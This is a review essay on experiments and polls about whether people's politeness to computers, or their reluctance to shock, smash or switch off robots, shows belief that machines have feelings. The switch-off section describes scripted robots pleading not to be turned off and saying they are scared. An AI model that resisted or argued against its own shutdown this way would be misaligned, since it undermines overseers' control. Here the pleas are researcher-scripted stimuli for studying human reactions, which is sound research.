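In 2020, Benedikt Leichtmann and Verena Nitsch published a replication with robots. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other replication and records this one as failed. They recruited 107 students at the German armed forces' university in Munich to chat for a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, which asked about pets and favourite colours. Then either Pepper itself, a tablet computer or a smaller robot called NAO read out questions about how likeable Pepper was and how well the conversation had gone, and the students answered aloud.

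On a five-point scale, students rated Pepper's likability at an average of 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when NAO asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. The difference between the two robots is in the direction expected if students were being polite to Pepper, but it could easily be due to chance. A wish to spare Pepper's feelings also can't explain why the ratings were highest when the tablet asked. Every group rated the quality of the conversation above 4 out of 5 on average, so perhaps few students had any criticism to soften.

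Leichtmann and Nitsch also reviewed earlier attempts. Hoffmann and colleagues used MAX, a life-sized animated man. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula varied both the computer and the website that asked the questions, and Carolus and colleagues used smartphones. Differences in the table are in standard deviations.

| Test | Machine | People | Better ratings when the machine asked about itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
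| Nass, Moon and Carney | Desktop computer | 10 per group | Yes, by 1.07 to 2.06 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Virtual agent | 63 | For competence, by 0.66 compared with a questionnaire in the same room; not on three other scales |
| Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula | Computers and websites | 72 | Not for computers; a difference of 0.49 between websites |
| Carolus and colleagues | Smartphones | 108 | Not compared with another phone (0.02); by 0.57 compared with the participant's own phone |
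| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Humanoid robot | 107 | Not reliably: 0.41 compared with another robot, −0.06 compared with a tablet |
| Heyselaar | Desktop computer | 132 | No (−0.03) |

Carolus and colleagues expected people to be franker on their own phones because they feel closer to them. But people holding their own phone may also compare the other phone with it and like the other one less, which is unrelated to politeness. Most of these studies were too small to rule out a modest effect. Leichtmann and Nitsch calculated that they would have needed 222 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology.

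Heyselaar's test is the closest to the original. Of the 132 participants from a Dutch university, 74 rated a computer on that same computer and 58 rated it on an identical one next door. Both groups gave it an average rating of 5.7. With a sample of this size, a true effect larger than about a third of a standard deviation is unlikely.

In the original study, people rated a computer lower when a different computer asked for the rating than when it asked about itself. In the replication, ratings given to a different computer were as high as those the original participants had given when the computer asked about itself. Heyselaar suggests that people may now assume that all computers are connected, in which case they could have been polite to both. A paper questionnaire would have helped to test this, since people are unlikely to think paper is connected to the computer, but Heyselaar didn't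 include one because paper might change the answers for other reasons. The similar averages aren't strong evidence that people were polite to both computers, because Dutch students in 2022 may use rating scales more generously than Stanford students did in the early 1990s.

### A fading novelty or a lucky result

Heyselaar thinks that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. The Stanford students used computers every day, but mainly for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that taught them and displayed praise for its own teaching was new to them. According to Heyselaar, later studies found social reactions to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to robots in 2021. In another study, people chatted with the same chatbot for three weeks and liked it less after each conversation.

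If this is right, it contradicts an important part of the original theory. The hypothesis that computers are social actors (CASA) was supposed to hold for everyone and not wear off. Reeves and Nass argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things, mostly people, behaved in rich social ways, so people respond automatically to social cues wherever they meet them. By their argument, thirty years of using computers should not change this response.

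The other possibility is that the effect was never robust. Pepper was presumably new to nearly all of the Munich students, only five of whom had been in a robot experiment before, yet they were not reliably politer to its face. Heyselaar also counts a text chatbot from 2003 among the technologies that were no longer novel, although few people can have had much practice with chatbots by then. The large effects came from the smallest samples, as one would expect if the first results were largely luck. But the novelty account also predicts smaller effects in later studies, so the published record can't settle the matter. On balance, it favours the simpler explanation that politeness to machines is usually weak and that testing ten people per group made it look strong.

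*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) accepts Heyselaar's reading and asks which configurations of a computer "make it a social actor again". Language-model chatbots are the obvious candidates. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments used simple computers in single sessions, whereas today's chatbots can adapt to their users over time.

There is little evidence so far of a general revival of politeness to machines. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorted 250,000 conversations by the user's tone and classed 81.5 percent as blunt, meaning terse commands without softening. Only 5.6 percent were polite and 0.4 percent deferential. In *Mind the Style* (2026), some people worked with a friendly chatbot and others with a direct one. They showed little sign of copying their chatbot's style, though they should have if people return courtesies automatically.

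People's responses also depend heavily on what they think they are talking to. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labeled as human. In the much earlier *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had people converse with a scripted program and found that they did more to build a relationship if they thought it was a person. An automatic response to social cues shouldn't depend so heavily on a label. But none of these studies repeated the 1999 test with a chatbot asking about itself, so they are more relevant to CASA in general than to flattering ratings.

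### Leaving a robot the better choice

Courtesy can also show in small acts. *One size fits all?* (Nientimp, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used a task from research on "social mindfulness", which means taking account of other people's wishes in everyday choices. A participant picks one of three pens, two blue and one black, knowing that someone else will then pick from the other two. Taking a blue pen is the considerate choice because it leaves the other party a choice of colours.

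Thirty-two people took home Cozmo, a small robot that displays emotions and plays games, and spent at least 20 minutes a day with it for three days. By the third day they rated it as more humanlike. But they were no more likely to leave Cozmo a choice than expected from their own preferences, on either the first or the last day. Those who found it most humanlike were less considerate by the end, though that may have been chance.

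Participants in the original task may have seen no point in leaving a pen for a robot. Nientimp and colleagues had other people rate how useful the objects in that task were, and the average was 1.30 out of 10 for a robot and 5.76 for a human. The researchers therefore chose new objects of about equal use to both, such as routers and USB sticks, and ran an online version with 200 people, who saw only a picture and a description of their partner. This time people did make considerate choices, with no reliable difference between human and robot partners. The increase in considerate choices was about 7 percent whether or not the robot was described as having emotions and intentions.

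The participants seem to have considered what a robot could use rather than whether it would be disappointed. Someone might leave the right size of battery for a torch for the same reason, without believing that the torch has feelings. Ratings can also change when behaviour does not. In the Cozmo study, ratings of human likeness rose over three days, but people treated the robot no differently.

### Courtesy that its owner denies

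Even a large and reliable politeness effect would be poor evidence that people think machines have feelings, and the researchers who discovered the effect never claimed otherwise. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon argue that anthropomorphism cannot explain their findings. Their participants firmly denied treating the computer as a social being but behaved as if it were one. Nass and Moon concluded that people follow social scripts without thinking, much as a diner replies "you too" when a waiter wishes them a good meal. Citing the politeness experiments as proof that people believe in computer minds therefore contradicts Nass and Moon's theory.

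Reeves and Nass sometimes use the word "belief", as in their claim, quoted by Heyselaar, that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". But they mean a momentary acceptance of what seems real, which is closer to Gendler's alief than to anything a person would reason from or act on the next day. The denials aren't conclusive either, since an experienced computer user has good reason not to admit to sparing a machine's feelings. But the ratings could not identify any participants who secretly believed in those feelings.

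Participants might also have had a person in mind, such as the programmer. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave people identical sessions but told some they were dealing with a computer and others they were dealing with its programmers. If people thought of the programmer anyway, the two groups should have reacted alike, but they reacted differently, which Sundar and Nass took as evidence that people respond to the machine itself. However, an explicit instruction to think of a programmer is much stronger than a vague awareness that somebody built the machine. Leichtmann and Nitsch asked their students whether they had thought of "the human behind the machine" while rating Pepper, and the average answer was 3.30 out of 5, so some of the kindness may have been meant for the researchers.

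### Why people say "please" to a chatbot

Polls about politeness to AI give very different figures. In a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries in the summer of 2025, 43 percent said they regularly used "please" or "thank you", and Americans ranked near the bottom (KTVZ, *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*). Six months earlier, however, 67 percent of American users had said they were polite in a survey by the publisher Future (TechRadar, *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*). Both figures are far higher than the 6 percent of conversations that *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* classed as polite or deferential. The comparison is rough because the polls count people and that study counts conversations, but some respondents are probably describing the manners they would like to have.

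The best evidence that people can be polite to AI without believing it has feelings is in Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025), a survey of 2,189 British adults. Among the 1,807 to whom the question applied, 67 percent said they were always or sometimes polite to AI tools. (Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* reports this as "three in four", which fits only if people who are "hardly ever" polite are included.) In the whole sample, only 13 percent agreed that AI can feel emotion, and 64 percent disagreed. Even if all of the about 285 people who agreed were among the about 1,210 polite users, at least three-quarters of the polite users did not agree that AI can feel emotion.

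Some people who are polite to AI expect better answers in return. In the Ipsos survey, 36 percent thought that polite language makes a helpful answer more likely. Others are polite as a precaution. In Future's survey, 18 percent of the Americans who were polite to AI gave a possible AI uprising as their reason, though some of them were surely joking. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* reports that 39 percent of its 2,000 respondents expect their past behaviour towards AI to be taken into account one day. They may expect machines to bear grudges, or they may only expect companies to keep records.

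Many people are polite out of habit. Nass doubted that this explains politeness to computers, since people don't feel obliged to thank a rock for being strong. But habits need a trigger, such as an answer to a question, and a rock doesn't provide one. IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026) reports a poll of 1,500 adults for the card company Moonpig, in which 23 percent said they thank AI tools and 27 percent said they thank their satnav. The satnav serves as a rough control, since hardly anyone can think it has feelings. More of the respondents may own a satnav than use ChatGPT, so the figures don't show that people are ruder to chatbots, but they do show that people can thank a machine with little or no belief that it has feelings.

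Self-image is another reason. The other 82 percent of polite Americans in Future's survey said that it is "nice" to say "please" and "thank you", whether to an AI or a human. People can hold themselves to that standard whatever they think of the machine. The two answers add up to 100 percent, so respondents apparently could not choose habit or concern for the AI. A survey that also offered "because it might have feelings" would be easy to run and much more informative.

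People may also see politeness to machines as practice for dealing with other people. In 2018, Amazon introduced a feature that encouraged children to say "please" and "thank you" to its voice assistant, and an analyst quoted by TechRadar fears that rudeness to assistants will spread to how people treat one another. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* argues that behavior toward an AI does carry over to people when users see the AI as conscious. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, find little evidence that people take abusive habits from AI assistants into real life. Either way, a parent who makes a child thank a voice assistant is doing it for the child's sake, so the courtesy isn't evidence that the parent believes the assistant has feelings.

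### Who should ask the questions

Researchers who study chatbots often collect ratings in the chat window, and sometimes the AI conducts the interview, which has advantages. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please or impress an interviewer they took for a human than one they took for a computer, and *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) notes that people may be more forthcoming about sensitive subjects in automated surveys. But the same review cites work in which more conversational chatbots drew out more personal information but also slightly increased social desirability bias. A chatbot could therefore get candid answers about a subject like drinking but biased answers about itself.

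These experiments give little reason to expect politeness to distort ratings much, but they asked about competence and friendliness, and nobody knows whether ratings of feelings behave the same way. This would be easy to test. After the same conversation, the chatbot asks one group whether it has feelings, and a plain form on a separate website asks another group in the same words. The difference between the averages shows how much the choice of questioner matters. The form should make clear that the chatbot will not see the answers, or participants may be polite on both, as Heyselaar suspected. Using a form does not reduce demand effects, because it still comes from the same research team.

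The direction of the bias is harder to predict than it was for Nass and colleagues, whose computer praised its own performance to make the polite reply obvious. If a chatbot has talked about its loneliness, the polite answer is a high rating. But people may give ratings that are too low in the chat window if it has just told them that it is a language model without emotions, because the polite answer is then to agree. Researchers will need far more than ten people to detect such a difference, and nearly 400 in each group if it is about as large as the average demand effect, a fifth of a standard deviation.

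## Experiments in which people are asked to hurt, insult or switch off a machine

Refusing a researcher's instruction is harder than giving a robot a kind rating, so a person who won't hit a robot with a hammer seems to give better evidence of what they believe. They may think that the robot would suffer. But they could also refuse out of empathy with a display of pain, concern for the experimenter or the experimenter's property, doubt about the instruction, or a wish not to be the kind of person who smashes a polite machine. The researcher's authority is a reason to comply, and in the laboratory it usually outweighs the reasons to refuse.

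### Electric shocks and hammers

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told people to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a stranger who made mistakes in a memory test. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. In the version where the actor sat in the same room, 40 percent continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, repeated this version with a robot as the pupil. Twenty students and employees of a Dutch technical university taught it pairs of words and raised the voltage after each mistake. The robot shook its arms, asked them to stop and said the shocks were hurting it. If someone wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to carry on. All 20 went to 450 volts.

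People evidently have fewer scruples about a robot than about a person, although the comparison is with Americans of an earlier generation. All 20 participants complied, but if 14 percent of the population would refuse, a sample of that size would still contain no refusals about one time in 20. Compliance is also poor evidence that participants thought the robot could not suffer, since 40 percent of Milgram's participants carried on to the end despite having every reason to think that they were hurting a man. Some of the Dutch participants may also have assumed that engineers would not let a visitor damage their robot.

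In a second experiment, Bartneck and Hu used cheap toy robots that crawl towards light. Twenty-five students each guided one with a flashlight for three minutes. Some of the robots steered well, while others had one sensor turned down and kept veering to one side. A computer then announced that the robot was not intelligent enough, and the experimenter handed over a hammer and told the student to kill it before it could pass on its "genes". The students hit the clumsy robots about three times as often as the capable ones.

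The instruction, the hammer and the experimenter were the same for both kinds of robot, so none of these alone can explain the difference. Bartneck and Hu speculate that the capable robot seemed "sort of alive", but they acknowledge that it may have seemed more expensive instead. The number of blows is also hard to interpret. A student who pitied the robot might have struck it once, hard, to spare it suffering, or tapped it several times to do as little damage as possible, and the videos show both patterns. Hesitation before the first blow would have been more informative, but the camera failed to record sound for two-thirds of the participants.

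Several students said they felt bad, and one commented, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy". Nearly everyone on the usable recordings giggled or laughed. Bartneck and Hu point out that some of Milgram's participants also giggled, so the laughter doesn't show that the students were indifferent.

### A robot that asks to stay on

Switching a robot off doesn't damage it, so respect for property is a less likely reason to hesitate. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, Hoek and colleagues asked people to switch off a robot after playing a cooperative game with it. Participants hesitated three times as long if the robot had made intelligent and agreeable suggestions during the game. According to KAZU's *No Mercy For Robots* (2013), the robot also pleaded for its survival, but the researchers did not test the plea's effect.

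To find out whether people would still switch off a robot that objected, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with NAO, the small humanoid robot that Wallkötter and colleagues also used. They planned a week with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. NAO was chatty with some of them and mentioned its coming birthday, and was businesslike with the others. A voice from a loudspeaker then said that saving the data would take a while, and that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With 43 of the participants, NAO responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the other 42.

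Respect for property can't easily explain this difference, because NAO was equally valuable whether or not it objected. Worry about the experimenter and doubt about the instructions are harder to rule out. Students rated the announcement 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), so many were unsure what the experimenter wanted. They could have taken the robot's protest as a sign that something had gone wrong, or that the experiment was really testing how they would treat the robot.

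The 14 students who left the robot on gave their reasons, some more than one. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wanted to see whether it would go on interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. These answers don't show whether the students thought NAO was really afraid. One man wrote that "as a good human you do not want to bring anything or anyone" into a state of fear. He may have believed that NAO was frightened, but he was also describing the kind of person he wanted to be. Asking him directly whether a robot can be afraid would have helped to separate his beliefs about NAO from his wish to be a good person.

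Students who did switch NAO off took an average of 10 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't. After a plea, they took longer with the businesslike NAO (14.4 seconds on average) than with the chatty one (6.2 seconds), which had talked about its likes and experiences. If the delay measured belief in the robot's feelings, the chatty NAO should have produced the longer one. Horstmann and colleagues think the businesslike robot's plea contradicted the impression students had formed of it, and that they needed time to make sense of it. Students who were keen on technology showed the effect most clearly, perhaps because they were curious about what the robot would do next. A long hesitation can therefore reflect puzzlement or curiosity as well as pity.

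Switching off a robot can feel like more than a technical step even when the robot has no voice or face. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned over and appeared to watch. The students then pressed its off button. For some, the motors all cut out at once, and most of these students said that the arm had, in effect, died. For the others, the arm slowly folded itself up first, and most said that it went to sleep. They also liked the folding arm more and rated it as more intelligent, although the arm had behaved the same way in both groups until it was switched off. These descriptions don't establish that the students believed the arm had an inner life, since people also say that a phone has died without believing that phones have one.

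### A toy called Frank

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to hit a small insect-like toy with a mallet and timed how long they hesitated. One group first read that the toy was called Frank, was friendly but easily distracted, and liked the colour red. Another read that "this object" had been around the laboratory for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since. A third group read nothing. On average, people hesitated for 5.4 seconds after reading about Frank, 6.1 seconds after reading about the object, and 3.5 seconds after reading nothing. The effect of each story was barely statistically significant, and the test counted only differences in the expected direction, which makes significance easier to reach.

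The two stories made people hesitate about equally, although only Frank's mentioned feelings. If people hesitated because they thought the toy had feelings, Frank's story should have had a larger effect. Perhaps any history makes a toy seem more valuable to the people who work with it. A story may also make the instruction more puzzling, because it is odd to tell somebody about a toy's adventures and then ask them to crush it.

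Darling and colleagues tried to rule out the toy's value as the explanation by measuring empathic concern, the general tendency to feel compassion for others. The half of the participants with higher scores hesitated for 6.4 seconds, and the other half for 3.6. Among people whose toy did not move, empathic concern was correlated with hesitation if they had read a story (.37) but not if they hadn't (−.12). This is good evidence that people hesitated out of more than caution with someone else's belongings, because a careful person should also have hesitated without a story.

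It doesn't rule out concern for the experimenter, however. A compassionate person who has just learned that Frank has lived in the laboratory for months may not want to upset the staff by crushing him. The participants also filled in the empathy questionnaire after the mallet task, so hesitating to hit a toy may have led some of them to rate themselves as more compassionate. Even a perfect measure of compassion would show how easily people feel for others, not what they believe about a toy.

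### Distress without belief

Measuring bodily and brain responses avoids some of these difficulties, because people don't have to decide whether to obey anyone. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed people a video of someone torturing Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot. Horstmann and colleagues report that viewers became physiologically aroused and said they felt for the robot. In a brain-scanning study, watching someone mistreat Pleo produced activity in the limbic system, a set of brain areas involved in emotion, similar to that produced by watching someone mistreat a human. Suzuki and colleagues (2015) recorded the brain activity of 15 people who looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some in painful situations, such as a knife cutting a finger. The later part of one brain response was larger for the painful pictures, for both human and robot hands.

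Viewers were not told to harm anything, so worry about such an instruction cannot explain their reactions. They could still have disliked seeing someone wreck an expensive toy, or reacted to violence as such. The similar limbic activity more plausibly means that the sight of injury triggers part of the same reaction whatever people think of the victim. If it meant similar beliefs, the viewers would have had to think that a toy dinosaur suffers much as a human does, which is hard to believe.

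*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) provides the clearest evidence for this, because all of the participants knew that nobody was being hurt. Thirty-four people sat in a virtual-reality room and gave "shocks" to a computer-generated woman whenever she got a word wrong. Twenty-three of them could see and hear her as she complained, demanded to stop and finally slumped forward. The other 11 saw her only during the introductions and then read her answers as text, without any protests. Her appearance and movements were so unrealistic that nobody could have mistaken her for a real woman.

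Six of the 23 people who could see her stopped before the last shock, three of them with only one shock left to give. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop at some point, compared with one of the 11 in the text group. The average heart rate of those who could see her rose from 70 beats per minute before the task to 78 near its end, while in the text group it rose at first and then fell back. When the woman stared at them and did not answer a question, they waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring her silence a mistake, compared with 7 seconds for the text group. Eight of those who could see her read the question again. Two later admitted stressing the right answers to help her.

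Respect for property can't explain this, since there was nothing to damage. Doubt about the instructions probably doesn't explain the long waits, because the experimenter had reminded both groups of the rule the first time the virtual woman failed to answer. The experimenter sat beside participants in both groups. Some of the waiting may have been conversational habit, because people wait for a reply when they can see a face. The two groups also differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show whether the face, the voice or the protests mattered most. Belief that a real person was in pain can't be the explanation. Some participants said they had to keep reminding themselves that nothing was really happening, and that they carried on only because of this.

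Readers can cry over Anna Karenina's death and, if asked, say at once that she never existed. In 1975 the philosopher Colin Radford asked how this is possible. Most philosophers who have discussed the question conclude that pity doesn't require a belief that somebody is suffering, and that vividly imagining the suffering is enough. So when participants say they felt sorry for a robot, this shows that its display affected them, but researchers still have to ask whether they believe the robot felt anything.

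Slater and colleagues argue that their participants were not just like people watching a film, because film audiences don't expect to change what happens, whereas the participants hesitated, repeated questions and withdrew. This difference shows that people can act on their feelings, at least while the scene lasts. It also makes refusals harder to interpret, because someone may withdraw to end their own discomfort while still certain that there is no victim.

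### Insults and humiliation

Most mistreatment of machines is milder than hitting them with a hammer. Horstmann and colleagues report that when researchers put a NAO robot in a semi-public place, passers-by were sometimes rude to it and sometimes polite or concerned. Participants in a laboratory are more careful of their image, so if they don't insult a robot, it may be only because someone is watching.

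Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), in *Pay Them No Mind*, studied what people think of robot abuse and whether they humiliate a robot themselves. Changing how much mind people explicitly attributed to the robot could change how acceptable they found its abuse. But people who attributed more mind to it were no less likely to mistreat it. If the ratings expressed a belief that the robot could be hurt, that belief had little influence on their behaviour. People may also have taken "mind" to mean intelligence, and teasing a clever robot can seem acceptable.

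*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes research in which people interacted with "Emma" and then learned that she was an advanced AI designed to replicate human psychology and emotions. Seventy percent attributed more sentience to an ant than to Emma. Many people who would feel bad about insulting Emma presumably kill ants without much thought.

### Harm that raises perceived mind

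People who think a machine can feel may be reluctant to hurt it, but seeing it harmed can also lead people to attribute more mind to it. *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) found in four experiments that people attributed more mind to a corpse, a patient in a vegetative state or a robot if somebody intentionally harmed it. In a fifth experiment, people attributed less mind to harmed victims who were already conscious. Ward and colleagues explain the increase by arguing that a wrong usually has a victim who can suffer, so when people see something that looks like a wrong, they infer that the victim can suffer.

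The effect exists for robots, but it is small. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), Wieringa, Müller and colleagues repeated the robot experiment twice online, with 429 and 677 people. Participants read about George, a complex social robot, and Dr Richardson, who either regularly oiled its circuits or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. Half read that George could detect and show emotions, and half read that it could not. They then rated their agreement that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

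| | Oiled | Stabbed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, George shows emotions | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| First experiment, George does not | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Second experiment, George shows emotions | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Second experiment, George does not | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Every average is below 4, the midpoint, so even readers of the stabbing story mostly disagreed that George could feel pain, though a little less firmly than the others. In the second experiment, the text also stated whether Dr Richardson knew that the treatment harmed the robot. This hint that the robot could be harmed may have led some readers to give higher ratings, much as participants rated Corion as more sentient after reading about its pleasure in a breeze.

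Harm did not change ratings of George's mind as a whole in either experiment, and statistical analysis suggested that this was because two opposite effects cancelled out. Readers of the stabbing story rated George's pain higher, and people who rated its pain higher also credited it with more mind. But among people who gave similar pain ratings, those who had read about the stabbing credited George with less mind. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that some readers may have played down George's mind to make the harm seem acceptable, or had second thoughts after an automatic reaction. Because the pain and mind ratings came from the same questionnaire, the analysis can't show that one caused the other.

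Harming George also had a much larger effect on how readers saw Dr Richardson, whom they judged far less helpful and caring in general. This supports self-image as an explanation for refusals, because a participant who is certain that a robot feels nothing can still foresee how smashing it would make them look.

The harm-made mind creates a problem for any study that asks people to hurt a robot and has them rate its mind afterwards. Suppose a woman refuses to hit a robot and then rates its capacity for pain 4 out of 7. She may have refused because she thought it might feel pain, but the request to hurt it may instead have led her to think of it as a victim. Having refused, she may also feel that a rating of 1 would make her look silly. A man who did hit the robot has a motive to say that it felt nothing. Responses like these would produce a correlation between belief and refusal even if neither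 person had an opinion on the matter beforehand. Researchers could avoid this by asking about robots' feelings a week earlier, among many unrelated questions.

The same findings also support a reply to the argument about Anna Karenina. Sympathy may start without belief, but strong, prolonged sympathy may produce it. People often treat their feelings as information, so a user who has felt sorry for a companion chatbot every evening for a year may come to think there must be something to feel sorry for. Sympathy can also affect what people see. In a small pilot test, Slater and colleagues had three people shock a virtual woman who showed no discomfort. One of them saw signs of discomfort that nobody had programmed, and felt uneasy about continuing.

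The reply that sympathy may later lead to belief is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Reading a short story once changed George's pain ratings by a few tenths of a point, and nobody checked whether the change lasted until the next day. People also cry over the same film many times without starting to believe in its characters, though films don't respond to their viewers. Even if the reply is right, sympathy would only be a possible cause of later belief, so measuring it would not show whether people already held the belief.

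### What a refusal to smash a robot is worth

Horstmann and colleagues recommend comparing how people react to switching off a robot with how they react to switching off an ordinary device. Hardly any of these experiments included such a comparison. However, an earlier study by Wieringa and colleagues, cited by Oberlender and Erel, found that people felt guiltier after destroying a robot than after destroying an object that did not respond to them. An ordinary device is most useful as a control if it costs as much as the robot and participants know this.

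In a hypothetical experiment, researchers ask some people to smash a talking robot and others to smash a silent device of the same price. For half of each group, an experimenter stands nearby. The other half are alone in the room, get the instruction on a screen, and are told that the object is scrap that a recycling firm will collect in an hour.

| Share who refuse | Talking robot | Silent device | Difference |
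|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter present, object valuable | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| Experimenter absent, object declared scrap | 18% | 12% | 6 points |

Thirty percent of people would not hurt the robot, but 22 percent would not smash the comparison device either, and presumably none of them thought that it would suffer. They may have disliked the waste, doubted that the experimenter was serious or worried about flying splinters. Reporting only the 30 percent figure would therefore be misleading. The difference of 8 percentage points estimates how many additional people refuse because the object is a talking robot, though it doesn't show what about talking robots bothers them.

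Refusals fall by 12 points for the robot and 10 for the device when the experimenter leaves and the objects become scrap. Without testing each change separately, the researchers can't tell how much of either fall comes from the experimenter leaving and how much from the objects becoming scrap. The experimenter's absence removes the worry about upsetting someone, which should reduce refusals, but it also removes the pressure to obey, which may increase them. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants, and found that both the experimenter's distance and how firmly they gave orders affected obedience. The 12-point fall might therefore have been larger if some people hadn't felt freer to refuse.

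When the experimenter has left and the objects are worthless, the refusal rate is still 6 points higher for the robot than for the device. Either empathy or a belief that the robot can suffer might explain the difference. Unlike the device, the robot talks, and Slater and colleagues showed that a voice and a face can make people stop even when they are sure that no real person is there. Self-image could also contribute, since people can feel cruel even when they are alone. The share of people who believe the robot can suffer could also be larger than the difference in refusals, because some believers will smash the robot anyway, just as many of Milgram's participants kept shocking a man, and others would have refused to smash either object.

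The researchers would also need many robots. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the 6-point difference would be about 7 points, so the real difference could be zero. They would need about 550 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, and most of those people would use the hammer. Bartneck and Hu stopped at 25 students because they ran out of robots.

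To separate empathy from belief, the researchers could add a cheap doll that plays a recording of the robot's voice, and let participants press the play button beforehand. The doll would sound just as distressed, but nobody should think it feels anything. If 18 percent also refuse to smash the doll, the voice alone is enough to explain the 6-point difference. If only 12 percent refuse, the voice explains little, and it becomes more likely that some people spared the robot because of what they thought it was.

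## Indirect measures: gaze, reaction times, brain activity and games

Participants who refuse to smash a talking robot, or who rate its mind on a slider, know that their response will reveal something about them. To get around this, some researchers infer attitudes from how fast people respond, where they look, which parts of the brain are active or how they play a game, without ever asking whether a machine has a mind. *Mind Perception at Play* (Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason, which is that questionnaires can misrepresent what people think, partly because of social desirability. Someone who lowers a slider rating to avoid looking silly would find it much harder to change their reaction times by 20 milliseconds.

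Measuring a participant's reaction time helps show what he believes about robots only if those beliefs affect his speed and nothing else affects it in the same way.

### Sorting robots and words

In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort pictures and words as quickly as they can by pressing one of two keys. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster used the test on robots with and without eyes. In one round of such a test, robots with eyes share a key with words like "emotional" and "sensitive", while eyeless robots share the other key with words like "impassive" and "unfeeling". In another round, the researchers swap the pairing. If people average 700 milliseconds in the first round and 800 in the second (invented figures), they presumably associate feeling more with robots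 that have eyes than with eyeless ones.

In Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot’s mind* (2025), 200 people each rated pictures of 24 humanoid robots from 1 to 9 on capacities for agency, such as self-control, and experience, such as fear. Robots with eyes received higher ratings for both. Another 100 people took the Implicit Association Test (IAT), 49 with words about experience and 51 with words about agency, and both groups linked the words with eyes. The paper interprets this as a sign that eyes increase mind perception at an early, preconscious stage.

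Politeness is an unlikely explanation for the result, because participants weren't asked for their opinion of a robot. But the test measures only which of two kinds of robot people associate more strongly with which words. Someone who is certain that no robot feels anything could get the same score as someone who thinks that robots with eyes suffer. Similarly, people would probably pair "vampire" with "blood" faster than with "milk", whether or not they believe in vampires. The association could come from films, many of which feature lonely robots with big eyes, or from the robots' faces, since an eyeless face looks unfeeling partly because it has no expression. A teddy bear with and without its button eyes would be a useful control. If people also associated the bear's eyes with "sensitive", the robot result would be very weak evidence of belief.

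For example, removing the eyes weakened the link with experience especially sharply among people in the study who were very interested in new technology. This may be because such people already expect modern robots to have some level of feeling, as the researchers suggest, or because they have seen more pictures of robots with expressive eyes.

In *Real-World Implicit Association Task for Studying Mind Perception*, Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues (2024) adapted the test for live performers. Participants sat at a screen that turned transparent for six seconds, showing either a woman or the robot Pepper doing something such as waving or pretending to drink. Once the screen turned opaque again, they clicked on "High Experience" or "Low Experience". Among 55 adults under 36, the robot received fewer "high" answers than the woman. People also took longer to answer about the robot, and they moved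 the cursor further towards the option they did not choose.

The hesitation could mean that people were torn about whether the robot had feelings, or that they were puzzled by the question, which was whether the action they had seen *required* a high or low capacity to feel. The right answer isn't obvious for a robot that throws a kiss. The task is also less indirect than its name suggests. The researchers taught participants what "experience" meant and then had them choose an answer about it, so someone who wanted to seem sensible could still click "low".

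### Gaze and faces

People tend to look where others are looking. To measure this, researchers show a face that looks straight ahead and then shifts its eyes to the left or right. Half a second later a letter appears on one side of the screen, and the participant presses a key to identify it. People respond faster when the letter appears where the face was looking, and the time they save shows how strongly they followed its gaze.

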